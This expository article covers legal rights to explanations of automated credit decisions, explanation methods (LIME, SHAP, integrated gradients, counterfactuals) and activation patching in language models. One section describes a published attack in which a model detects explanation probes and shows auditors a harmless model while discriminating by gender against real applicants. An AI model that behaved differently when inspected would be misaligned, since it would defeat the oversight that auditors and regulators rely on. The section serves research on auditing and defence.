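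The agency's trade-secret argument succeeded only in part. A company that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant can see. Austria couldn't keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR but left the Vienna court to apply it, so the judgment doesn't set out the explanation CK should receive.

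### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role, even if the lender says its staff make the final decision. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) attributes this rule to an earlier Court of Justice case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

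The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive avoids the problem because its protections apply whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. As SmarterArticles explains, applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, and for a human to review the decision. These provisions apply from 20 November 2026.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must be based on output from a high-risk system on the Act's list, which includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

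Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, so the delay wouldn't automatically change its date, but it is less clear how the right would work for credit scoring until those requirements apply.

### What people expect from an explanation

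The legal preference for short explanations agrees with research on how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed that research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He argued that people who build explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions instead.

One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. A refused applicant might be asking why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it, or why it refused them and approved a colleague with the same income. Income might be a good answer to the first question, but it can't be the answer to the second. The two methods in the US commentary likewise contrast the applicant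 with different groups, so they can produce different reasons.

Miller also found that explanations are selective. Any event has many causes, and people don't expect to hear them all. They choose one or two, often the unusual ones. For example, someone explaining why a loan was refused wouldn't normally mention that the applicant applied for it, even though the refusal depended on that.

These findings describe what people ask for and accept, which is different from what is true or useful. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. A lender also has its own interests, and could give a cause that sounds reasonable while leaving out one that would embarrass it. A rule that explanations must be short therefore needs a second rule that they must name the factors that mattered most.

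### Reasons that justify and causes that produce

A "reason" for refusing credit can mean either a consideration that justifies the refusal, such as evidence that the applicant is unlikely to repay, or whatever caused the refusal. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and the same fact is often a reason in both senses. For example, an applicant's unpaid debts may have lowered the score, and they are also a sensible ground for refusing another loan.

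The two aims call for different accounts in the CFPB's example of an algorithm that refuses someone credit because of their profession. Suppose the applicant is a musician with a high, steady income and the algorithm is a neural network. A complete causal account would list the input data, every weight and activation, and the final sum that put the score below the cutoff. Every statement in it would be true, and an expert could use it to reproduce the score exactly.

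The musician couldn't use this description of the network's computation, though, and its length is only part of the reason. Even if an engineer marked the passages where "musician" lowered the score, the description would show only that the occupation counted against the applicant, not that it should have. To justify the refusal, the lender would need evidence that musicians default more often than other people with the same income, and the description can't provide that.

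Now suppose the lender writes "insufficient projected income" instead. This reason is false, because the network marked the musician down for being a musician, whatever they earned. Few applicants would find it strange, though, because lenders often refuse people for low expected income. The musician might reapply with better proof of income and get the same refusal.

The accurate letter would give "occupation" as the reason. This is a poor justification, and the musician may well think it absurd. But it names the cause in terms the musician understands, so the musician or a regulator can ask whether a lender should be using occupation at all. The "specific reasons" that US law requires are causes of this kind, at the level of input variables. The rule about "age of automobile" makes sense only on this reading, since it forces lenders to disclose a factor even when it looks like a bad reason.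 In the 2022 circular, the CFPB cited court decisions that described this as a safeguard, because lenders who know they will have to explain their decisions are less likely to discriminate.

### Whether a lawful explanation helps

Several legal and technical papers from 2026 argue that an explanation can satisfy the law and still be of little use to the person who receives it. SmarterArticles describes three of them. A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. The legal scholar Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". In the third paper, three researchers in Germany argue that the most popular explanation methods mathematically cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

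The most serious objection is that an accurate explanation may not show whether the model treated the applicant reasonably. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that debt lowered their score by 40 points. That would be true even if the model penalized debt far too harshly. A counterfactual explanation has the same limitation. If the lender says it would have approved the loan had the applicant's debt been €3,000 lower, the applicant learns how much debt the model would have accepted, but not whether that limit is reasonable.

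Under the reasoning behind these laws, an explanation should give the applicant a starting point for checking the decision, even if it doesn't prove the decision wrong. If the letter gives debt as the main reason and the applicant has no debt, they know that the file contains a mistake. The CFPB listed correcting such mistakes among the purposes of the US notice. The GDPR also gives applicants access to their own data and a right to contest the decision. CK's case shows that even a bad explanation can help. The information she received contradicted the refusal so plainly that the Vienna court doubted the information was true.

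This reply works well when the lender has the facts wrong, but less well when the facts are right and the model is at fault. The musician can confirm that the file says "musician", and the lender can truthfully give "occupation" as the reason, but neither shows whether musicians default more often. That would take data on many other borrowers. The Vienna court's expert had seen a version of this problem, so the list of required information included other people's scores. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, if the required information includes other people's protected data, the agency must give it to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

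## Explaining a decision from its inputs and outputs

A lender that scores applicants with a neural network has no table of points that shows why it refused someone. It usually looks for the reasons by changing the applicant's data and seeing how the output changes, without examining the steps inside the network.

An invented case illustrates the main methods. A lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. One applicant has a short credit history and several missed payments. The lender compares this applicant with a baseline, an otherwise identical person with a long credit history and no missed payments.

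| Credit history | Missed payments | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | No | 10% | Approve |
| Short | No | 14% | Approve |
| Long | Yes | 20% | Refuse |
| Short | Yes | 36% | Refuse |

The applicant is in the last row. A short history alone adds 4 percentage points to the baseline risk, and missed payments alone add 10. Together they add 26, which is 12 more than the sum of their separate effects. Those 12 points don't belong to either variable alone, and the methods differ largely in how they handle them.

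### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, as a way to explain single predictions of any model. The software makes many altered copies of the applicant's file and runs the lender's model on each one. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum, and gives the most weight to the copies that are closest to the real file. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

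$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

$f$ is the lender's model, $g$ is the simple model, and $G$ is the set of simple models to choose from. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the file, and $z'$ has a 1 for each of the applicant's values that the copy keeps and a 0 for each that it changes. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy becomes less like the real file. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, which keeps the number of variables in $g$ small enough for a person to understand.

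With two variables there are only four possible files. Suppose the applicant's own file has a weight of 1, a copy with one change has a weight of 1/2, and the baseline, with two changes, has a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting weighted sum is then

$$g = 4.7 + 12h + 18m$$

where $h$ is 1 for a short history and $m$ is 1 for missed payments. LIME therefore attributes 12 points to the history and 18 to the missed payments. If all four files count equally, however, the figures are 10 and 16, and if the weights fall off very steeply they approach 16 and 22. The lender's model is the same each time. The person running LIME has only changed what counts as "close".

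The simple model is also an approximation. In the first version, it estimates the applicant's risk at 34.7% instead of 36%, and the baseline's at 4.7% instead of 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a model is strongly non-linear even near the case in question, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

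Even a rough approximation can reveal that a model is bad when its accuracy looks good. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

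### Shapley values and SHAP

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members when some of them earn more together than apart. Input variables raise the same problem. The Shapley value of variable $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all input variables, and $S$ is any set of them that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The formula looks worse than it is. It amounts to starting from the baseline, switching the variables to the applicant's values one at a time, and noting how far the output moves when $i$ changes. After doing this in every possible order, one takes the average. Two variables have only two orders:

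| Order | Short history adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| History first | 4 | 22 |
| Missed payments first | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 16 |

The Shapley values are 10 points for the history and 16 for the missed payments. Each value includes half of the extra 12 points, and together they equal the full 26-point gap between the baseline and the applicant.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP family of methods on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that only one way of dividing the output meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the model's output, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They also showed that LIME yields Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. These weights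 force the simple model to match the original model's output exactly for the applicant and the baseline, which in the example lowers LIME's 12 and 18 to 10 and 16.

The proof determines how to divide the output only once $v$ has been chosen. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the missing values have to be filled in. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, $v(S)$ is the model's average output over cases that share the applicant's values for the variables in $S$. This average is hard to calculate, so a common shortcut is to treat the variables as independent and fill in the missing values from other people's files. The number of sets $S$ also doubles with each extra variable. A loan file with 20 variables has more than a million sets, so the software usually works from a sample of them.

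The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who also has a short history. The comparison now starts at 14%, and the missed payments account for all 22 points of the difference and the short history for none. A letter based on this comparison wouldn't mention credit history. The CFPB's two comparison groups led to different reasons in the same way. For a model that is a weighted sum, and with the independence shortcut, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the variable's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. This is the same as the CFPB's comparison with all applicants, apart from the sign.

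### Integrated gradients

Gradients, the measures of sensitivity behind saliency maps, are an obvious basis for attribution because software can compute them efficiently for a neural network, but they fail when the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so attribution by gradient would give the network's only input no credit for the output.

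Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method needs inputs that can vary smoothly, so suppose that $h$ and $m$ can take any value from 0 to 1 and that the lender's network computes the risk as $10 + 4h + 10m + 12hm$, which reproduces the four rows of the table. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the gradient for the history is $4 + 12\alpha$, which averages 10, and the gradient for the missed payments is $10 + 12\alpha$, which averages 16. The plain gradients at the applicant's end of the line are 16 and 22. They add up to 38, far more than the 26 points being explained, because each includes the extra 12 in full.

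Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here, but not in general. For a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole result to the first number because it limits the output, while the Shapley rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. They had argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable variables alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. The paper gives four sets of conditions that do single the method out, though, as with SHAP, such a proof is persuasive only to the extent that its conditions are.

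Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, however differently the networks are built. This is sensible when explaining a decision to a loan applicant, whom both networks would treat identically, but it means the method can't trace the steps a network took. If one language model recalled "Austin" directly, another worked it out by way of Texas, and the two gave the same output for every prompt, their attributions would be the same.

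### Counterfactual explanations

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all divide up a number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking instead for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different result. Their search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

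where $x$ is the applicant's file, $x'$ is an altered file, $y'$ is the output the applicant would need, and $d$ is the distance between the two files. The first term pulls the output towards the target and the second keeps the change small. In practice the software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and tries again until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Most of the difficulty is in $d$. A change of €1,000 in income is hard to compare with a change of one year in credit history. Wachter and colleagues suggest

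$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of variable $k$, a measure of how much people typically differ on that variable. A given change therefore counts as smaller when people differ more on the variable. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two variables, which makes them easy to put into a sentence.

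The credit example has only three altered files to try. Removing the missed payments lowers the risk to 14%, and the lender approves. Lengthening the history lowers it to 20%, and the lender still refuses. Changing both lowers it to 10%, and the lender approves, but this changes more than necessary. The counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had missed no payments.

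The counterfactual omits the short history, although its Shapley value was 10 points. The results differ because Shapley values divide the gap between 10% and 36%, whatever the lender's cutoff, while a counterfactual explains the decision, which depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 25%, either change alone would have been enough, so the applicant could receive two counterfactuals. With a cutoff of 12%, the applicant would have needed both changes.

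A lender that used SHAP would list "missed payments" and "short credit history" as its reasons, in that order. A lender that used the counterfactual would write, "We would have approved your application if your file had shown no missed payments." Both letters are true but could mislead. An applicant who received the first might wait for a longer history, reapply with the missed payments still on file, and be refused again at 20%. The second omits the effect of the short history, which made the missed payments count for 22 points instead of 10. A lender could send both letters, since US law requires the factors behind a refusal, which suits the first, and the Court of Justice's suggestion in CK's case is closer to the second.

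### Methods that disagree about the same case

In the worked example, every method ranks missed payments above the short history. With real files, which have more variables, the methods often disagree about which ones matter. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom said they had often met such disagreements. One interviewee described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

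Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods, including integrated gradients, on four datasets. These included German Credit, which has 20 input variables for each of 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, which has seven for each US criminal defendant. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the variables in partly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, perhaps because it has more variables to rank. It was worse still on news articles, where the variables are words and most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

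Some pairs of methods did agree. LIME and SHAP ranked regions of photographs similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But for the same photographs, the single-pixel rankings from integrated gradients and another gradient method had a correlation of 0.001.

These methods define "contribution" differently, so it's no surprise that they give different numbers. In the worked example, the figures for the short history range from 10 to 16 for the same model. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 said that the numbers from different methods weren't comparable. But they expected the methods to agree on the top variables, their order and their direction, and a letter with up to four reasons depends on these. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method,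 or didn't know.

Methods could agree and still be wrong, so researchers need to test their accuracy on cases where the correct explanation is already known. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) ran five methods on artificial data of this kind and found that correlation between the input variables affected the quality of the explanations more than the choice of method did. This is a problem for credit scoring, where income, debt and credit history are all related.

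### Unrealistic inputs and models built to deceive

Correlated variables can make explanations from LIME and SHAP unreliable because of how these methods alter files. If the software changes each variable separately, it can pair a 20-year-old applicant with somebody else's 15-year credit history. The lender's model had no such applicant in its training data, so its output for that file may be close to arbitrary, yet the explanation is partly based on it. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that Shapley values would have this problem.

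Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest lender could exploit the problem. They first trained a detector to tell real files from altered copies. They then built a model $e$ that behaves differently on each:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real file} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is a discriminatory model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. Real applicants get their decisions from $f$, but LIME and SHAP work mostly with altered copies of the applicants' data, so they mostly explain $\psi$.

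On German Credit, Slack and colleagues made $f$ decide on gender alone and $\psi$ on the size of loan payments relative to income. They tested the combined model on held-out applicants. LIME ranked loan payments as the most important variable for 91% of them. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank gender first for 85%. The version built to fool LIME made the same decisions as $f$ about all the real applicants. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with $f$ on only 80% of them, because its detector misclassified some real applicants as altered copies.

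This attack depends on a lender who sets out to deceive, so it doesn't show that an honest lender's SHAP values are wrong. A regulator who compared the approval rates of men and women among real applicants would also catch the lender without any explanation method. The attack failed when the detector was poor, which suggests that more realistic copies would make LIME and SHAP harder to fool. Researchers have proposed defences, including the one in *SHLIME* (2025).

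A lender can also mislead people without building a deceptive model. It can choose the method, baseline and neighbourhood width that produce the explanation it prefers. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that most people who ask for an explanation have interests opposed to those of the provider, and that explanation methods of this kind are therefore unsuitable for achieving the law's aims. Their argument is strongest where nobody checks the lender's choices. If a regulator fixed the method and baseline in advance, the lender would have much less choice.

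### Changes that applicants can't make

Counterfactuals can also involve unrealistic inputs, as Wachter and colleagues found in their own experiments. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. For each of five students, they searched for the smallest change to these inputs that would make the network predict an average grade. Race was either 0 or 1 in the data, but with their first distance measure the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, although the five students' real averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7.

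Scaling each variable by how much it varies kept the explanations from changing the students' grades. The explanations for the three white students changed only their LSAT scores, while those for the two Black students also changed their race to white.

Students can't act on a counterfactual that changes their race, but it is valuable evidence because it shows that the network's prediction for these students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since a change to some other input may have been smaller.

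Searching only among variables that people can change would help someone who wants to reapply, but *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes an objection by Karimi and colleagues that still applies. A counterfactual specifies what would have to be different but not how to bring it about, and the search treats the variables as if each could change without affecting the others. The applicant in the example can't undo their missed payments. They can wait until the missed payments drop off the file, but by then their credit history will be longer too, and the predicted risk will be nearer 10% than 14%. In other cases the side effects could work against the applicant. Karimi and colleagues would therefore search for the set of actions that requires the least effort, using a causal model of how the variables affect one another.

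Wachter and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They replied that accurate causal models are very hard to build and even harder to explain to a layperson, and that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. The second reply is a good one, because if the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, correcting the file changes only that variable, as the search assumes. But this doesn't help an applicant whose file is accurate and who wants to know what to do next.

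### Whether the decision was wrong

Some applicants don't want advice, because they think the lender has misjudged them. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask whether an explanation could ever prove a misjudgment. They judge a decision by the lender's own standard. In the credit example, a refusal is wrong if the true default rate among people with the same file is below 15%. The applicant has an explanation of the decision and some common-sense rules about how lending should work. The researchers generously assume that these rules are correct.

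Suppose the applicant, whom the lender refused at an income of €30,000, learns that it would have approved them at €30,050. They object that two people so alike should get the same decision. If the applicant is right, the lender has made a mistake about one of the two, but the mistake may be approving the person with €30,050. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind means there is an error somewhere near the applicant's file, and they give a counterexample to show that the error needn't be in the applicant's own case.

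LIME supports an even weaker conclusion than a counterfactual does. It might show that asking for a larger loan lowers the predicted risk, which seems absurd. Under certain conditions, such a result can show that the model has misjudged the risk for this applicant or a similar one, but the error may be too small to change anyone's decision. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. It can reveal a wrong decision among similar cases but, like a counterfactual, it can't show that this applicant's decision was wrong. Since nearly every model makes some errors, none of these findings gives a lender much reason to reverse a refusal.

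The theorems don't cover SHAP, though one variant is dismissed in a footnote because it relies on files far from the applicant's own. The result doesn't apply to every complaint either, because "wrong" here means only that the lender misjudged the risk. An applicant can also object that the lender used information it had no right to use. Huang and Grote defend counterfactuals as support for this kind of objection. If a job applicant learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, they have grounds to demand a review, even if a smaller change would also have got them the interview.

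The right counterfactual can be difficult to find. A company that sends an applicant only one can choose a harmless one. Even a well-meaning company might have to check many, because a model could reject a woman of colour and accept a white man with the same qualifications, even if changing only her race or only her gender would not change the result. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants run a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing through the model.

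Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to be able to try out alternative data, because they think proof of incorrect data is one of three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision. If the applicant in the example proves that the missed payments aren't theirs, the lender's own model puts the risk at 14%, and the refusal becomes hard to defend without doubting the model. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, although Freiesleben and colleagues present it as going beyond standard explanation methods. The counterfactual shows which error would change the decision, and the applicant then proves that the data contains that error.

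Evidence the model didn't use can also overturn a decision, in their view, much as early drafts of an essay might clear a student accused of cheating. The remaining kind of evidence comes from other models. A lender could usually have trained many models that are as accurate overall as the one it chose but give different answers for particular people. Suppose 60 out of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 40 would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about this person, and the lender has no particular reason to think its own model isn't one of them. The usual explanation methods wouldn't reveal this, because each describes a single model.

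### Rudin's argument for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can read instead. In Slack and colleagues' summary, she objects that after-the-fact explanations may not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations instead of information about the original computation. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong on some inputs, and the applicant can't tell which ones.

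The worked example supports Rudin's argument well. The lender's whole model fits into a table with four rows, which the lender could print in the refusal letter. The applicant could then see that the combination of problems counted especially heavily against them and that the missed payments alone would have led to a refusal. The lender wouldn't have to define a neighbourhood or fill gaps with other people's data.

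Lundberg and Lee accept that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. They developed SHAP because complex models are often more accurate, so the argument depends largely on accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, state the usual view that more accurate models tend to be harder to read, but acknowledge that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Rudin denies a general trade-off, especially for data such as loan files, where every variable already means something to people.

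A recent comparison on credit data favours the usual view. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe, 15.2% of which ended in default within a year. Logistic regression, a readable model that adds up weighted variables and converts the total into a probability, ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter about 73% of the time (an AUC of 0.734). A neural network did so about 79% of the time (an AUC of 0.792), an improvement most lenders would pay for.

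But logistic regression is a weak champion for readable models. Given the first three rows of the worked example, it would predict a risk of about 27% for the applicant instead of 36%, because it has no way to represent the extra cost of the combination. A readable model can do better than this. Mumuni and Mumuni describe generalised additive models, which replace each fixed weight with a curve that people can plot and inspect:

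$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x_i)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $b$ is a constant and $f_i$ is the curve for variable $i$. Curves alone wouldn't capture the combination either, but a designer can add separate terms for a few important pairs of variables and keep the model readable. Alcarva compared logistic regression only with a neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees and is also hard to read. Logistic regression, the simplest readable model, did worse than the network on one lender's data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap a better readable model would close.

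Opacity is a problem for lenders too. According to a white paper from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, a lender with an opaque scoring system has trouble identifying and correcting mistaken scores. Methods that explain single decisions also have a theoretical problem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note that guarantees for these methods exist only for simple decision functions, which least need explaining.

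A readable model can still be unfair. Alcarva's logistic regression did not use sensitive characteristics as inputs, but a disadvantaged group still had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning it received favourable decisions at about two thirds of the comparison group's rate. The neural network was worse, at 0.58. Training the network with a method designed to reduce the disparity raised its ratio to 0.84, and with an AUC of 0.765 it was still more accurate than the regression. On these figures, a regulator who cared most about unequal outcomes might prefer the corrected network to the uncorrected regression, even though the network is opaque.

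Mumuni and Mumuni warn that when input variables are correlated, a coefficient no longer reliably shows how much its variable contributes. If people with high debts also tend to miss payments, a regression may put most of the weight on either variable and predict about equally well, so which one appears in the refusal letter may depend mostly on chance variation in the data. Even with a model as readable as the four-row table, the lender must still decide whether to list both problems in the letter or name the one change that would have led to approval.

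## Finding the internal components that cause a token

A lender could print the four-row credit model in a letter, but not a language model, so researchers have to experiment on a language model's internals to find out how it produced a token.

GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million weights, continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Input attribution would probably show that "Mary" and both mentions of "John" influenced the answer, but not how the model used them. The model could have chosen the first name in the sentence or the name that appears only once.

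Rewording the sentence can rule out some of these possibilities. If the model still answers "Mary" when the sentence begins "When John and Mary", it isn't just choosing the first name. But some procedures give the same answer on every ordinary sentence. For example, a model could avoid "John" by tracking either the repeated name itself or the position where that name first appeared. To tell these apart, researchers have to change something inside the network.

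### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's output to see how the answer changes. Researchers can set the output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation is a gentler version that replaces the output with its average over many prompts. This removes the information that varies between the prompts and keeps what they have in common.

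Even a clean ablation can be hard to interpret. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations carry the information that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that the sentence states a location. Ablating a component that handles any of these could stop the model from answering "Rome". Activation patching lets a researcher vary one of them and hold the others fixed. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and swapping in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language.

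The procedure takes three runs of the model, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) set out in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", which differs in the respect under study.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved one. The rest of the network computes as usual.

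To measure the effect, researchers usually take the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". They then calculate how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch closed:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one, and 1 after the researcher patches one head. The patch restores (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 3/5 of the gap. The model now assigns "Paris" about 2.7 times the probability of "Rome", even though the prompt mentions the Colosseum.

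Heads affect one another, so the fractions restored by separate patches needn't add up to 1, and this head's 3/5 can't be read as its share of the total effect. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower. A patch that only removed the model's information about the landmark could leave "Paris" and "Rome" equally likely. The logit difference would then be 0, which the formula counts as restoring 2/5 of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

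They still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their direct contributions to the logit difference roughly add up too. A component that favours all cities equally raises both logits by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged. Contributions to probability don't add up this way, because the same two-point rise in a logit can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the token's starting probability.

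The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the result, since patching finds only components that handle whatever differs between the two prompts. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject. When Zhang and Nanda did this to look for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, they found a clear peak around layer 16. The peak almost disappeared when they swapped in another subject instead. They recommend swapping, and suspect that noise creates activations unlike any the model normally computes, much the same problem that LIME and SHAP have with unrealistic loan files.

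### Necessity and sufficiency

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation was *necessary*. These sound like mirror images, but Heimersheim and Nanda show that they can give opposite results. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer:

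| How C works | Clean A copied into corrupted run | Corrupted A copied into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Answer returns | No effect |

In the first case, restoring A has no effect because B is still corrupted. In the second, corrupting A has no effect because B still works. Anyone who ran only one of the two tests could conclude that A was irrelevant.

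A sufficient component may not be the whole mechanism either. In an invented example from the same guide, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied, so a researcher who stopped after that test would miss the head.

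Researchers test whether a whole circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by replacing the activations of everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists. They test whether the circuit is necessary by ablating it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

### Induction heads

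Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns such as "ABABA", were among the first mechanisms that researchers traced in language models. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described them in 2021 in tiny transformers with two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to larger models.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers because the second uses the first's output. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the positions of both Bs hold the information that an A came just before. At the final A, the induction head in the later layer attends to the positions that follow an A, which are the two Bs, and copies the token there, raising the logit for "B".

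This works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested models on a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, and raised that token's logit.

Olsson and colleagues also hypothesized that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this by comparing the model's error at the 500th token with its error at the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved sharply just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement happened at that time too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the in-context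 learning. For large models, they said their evidence was mostly correlational.

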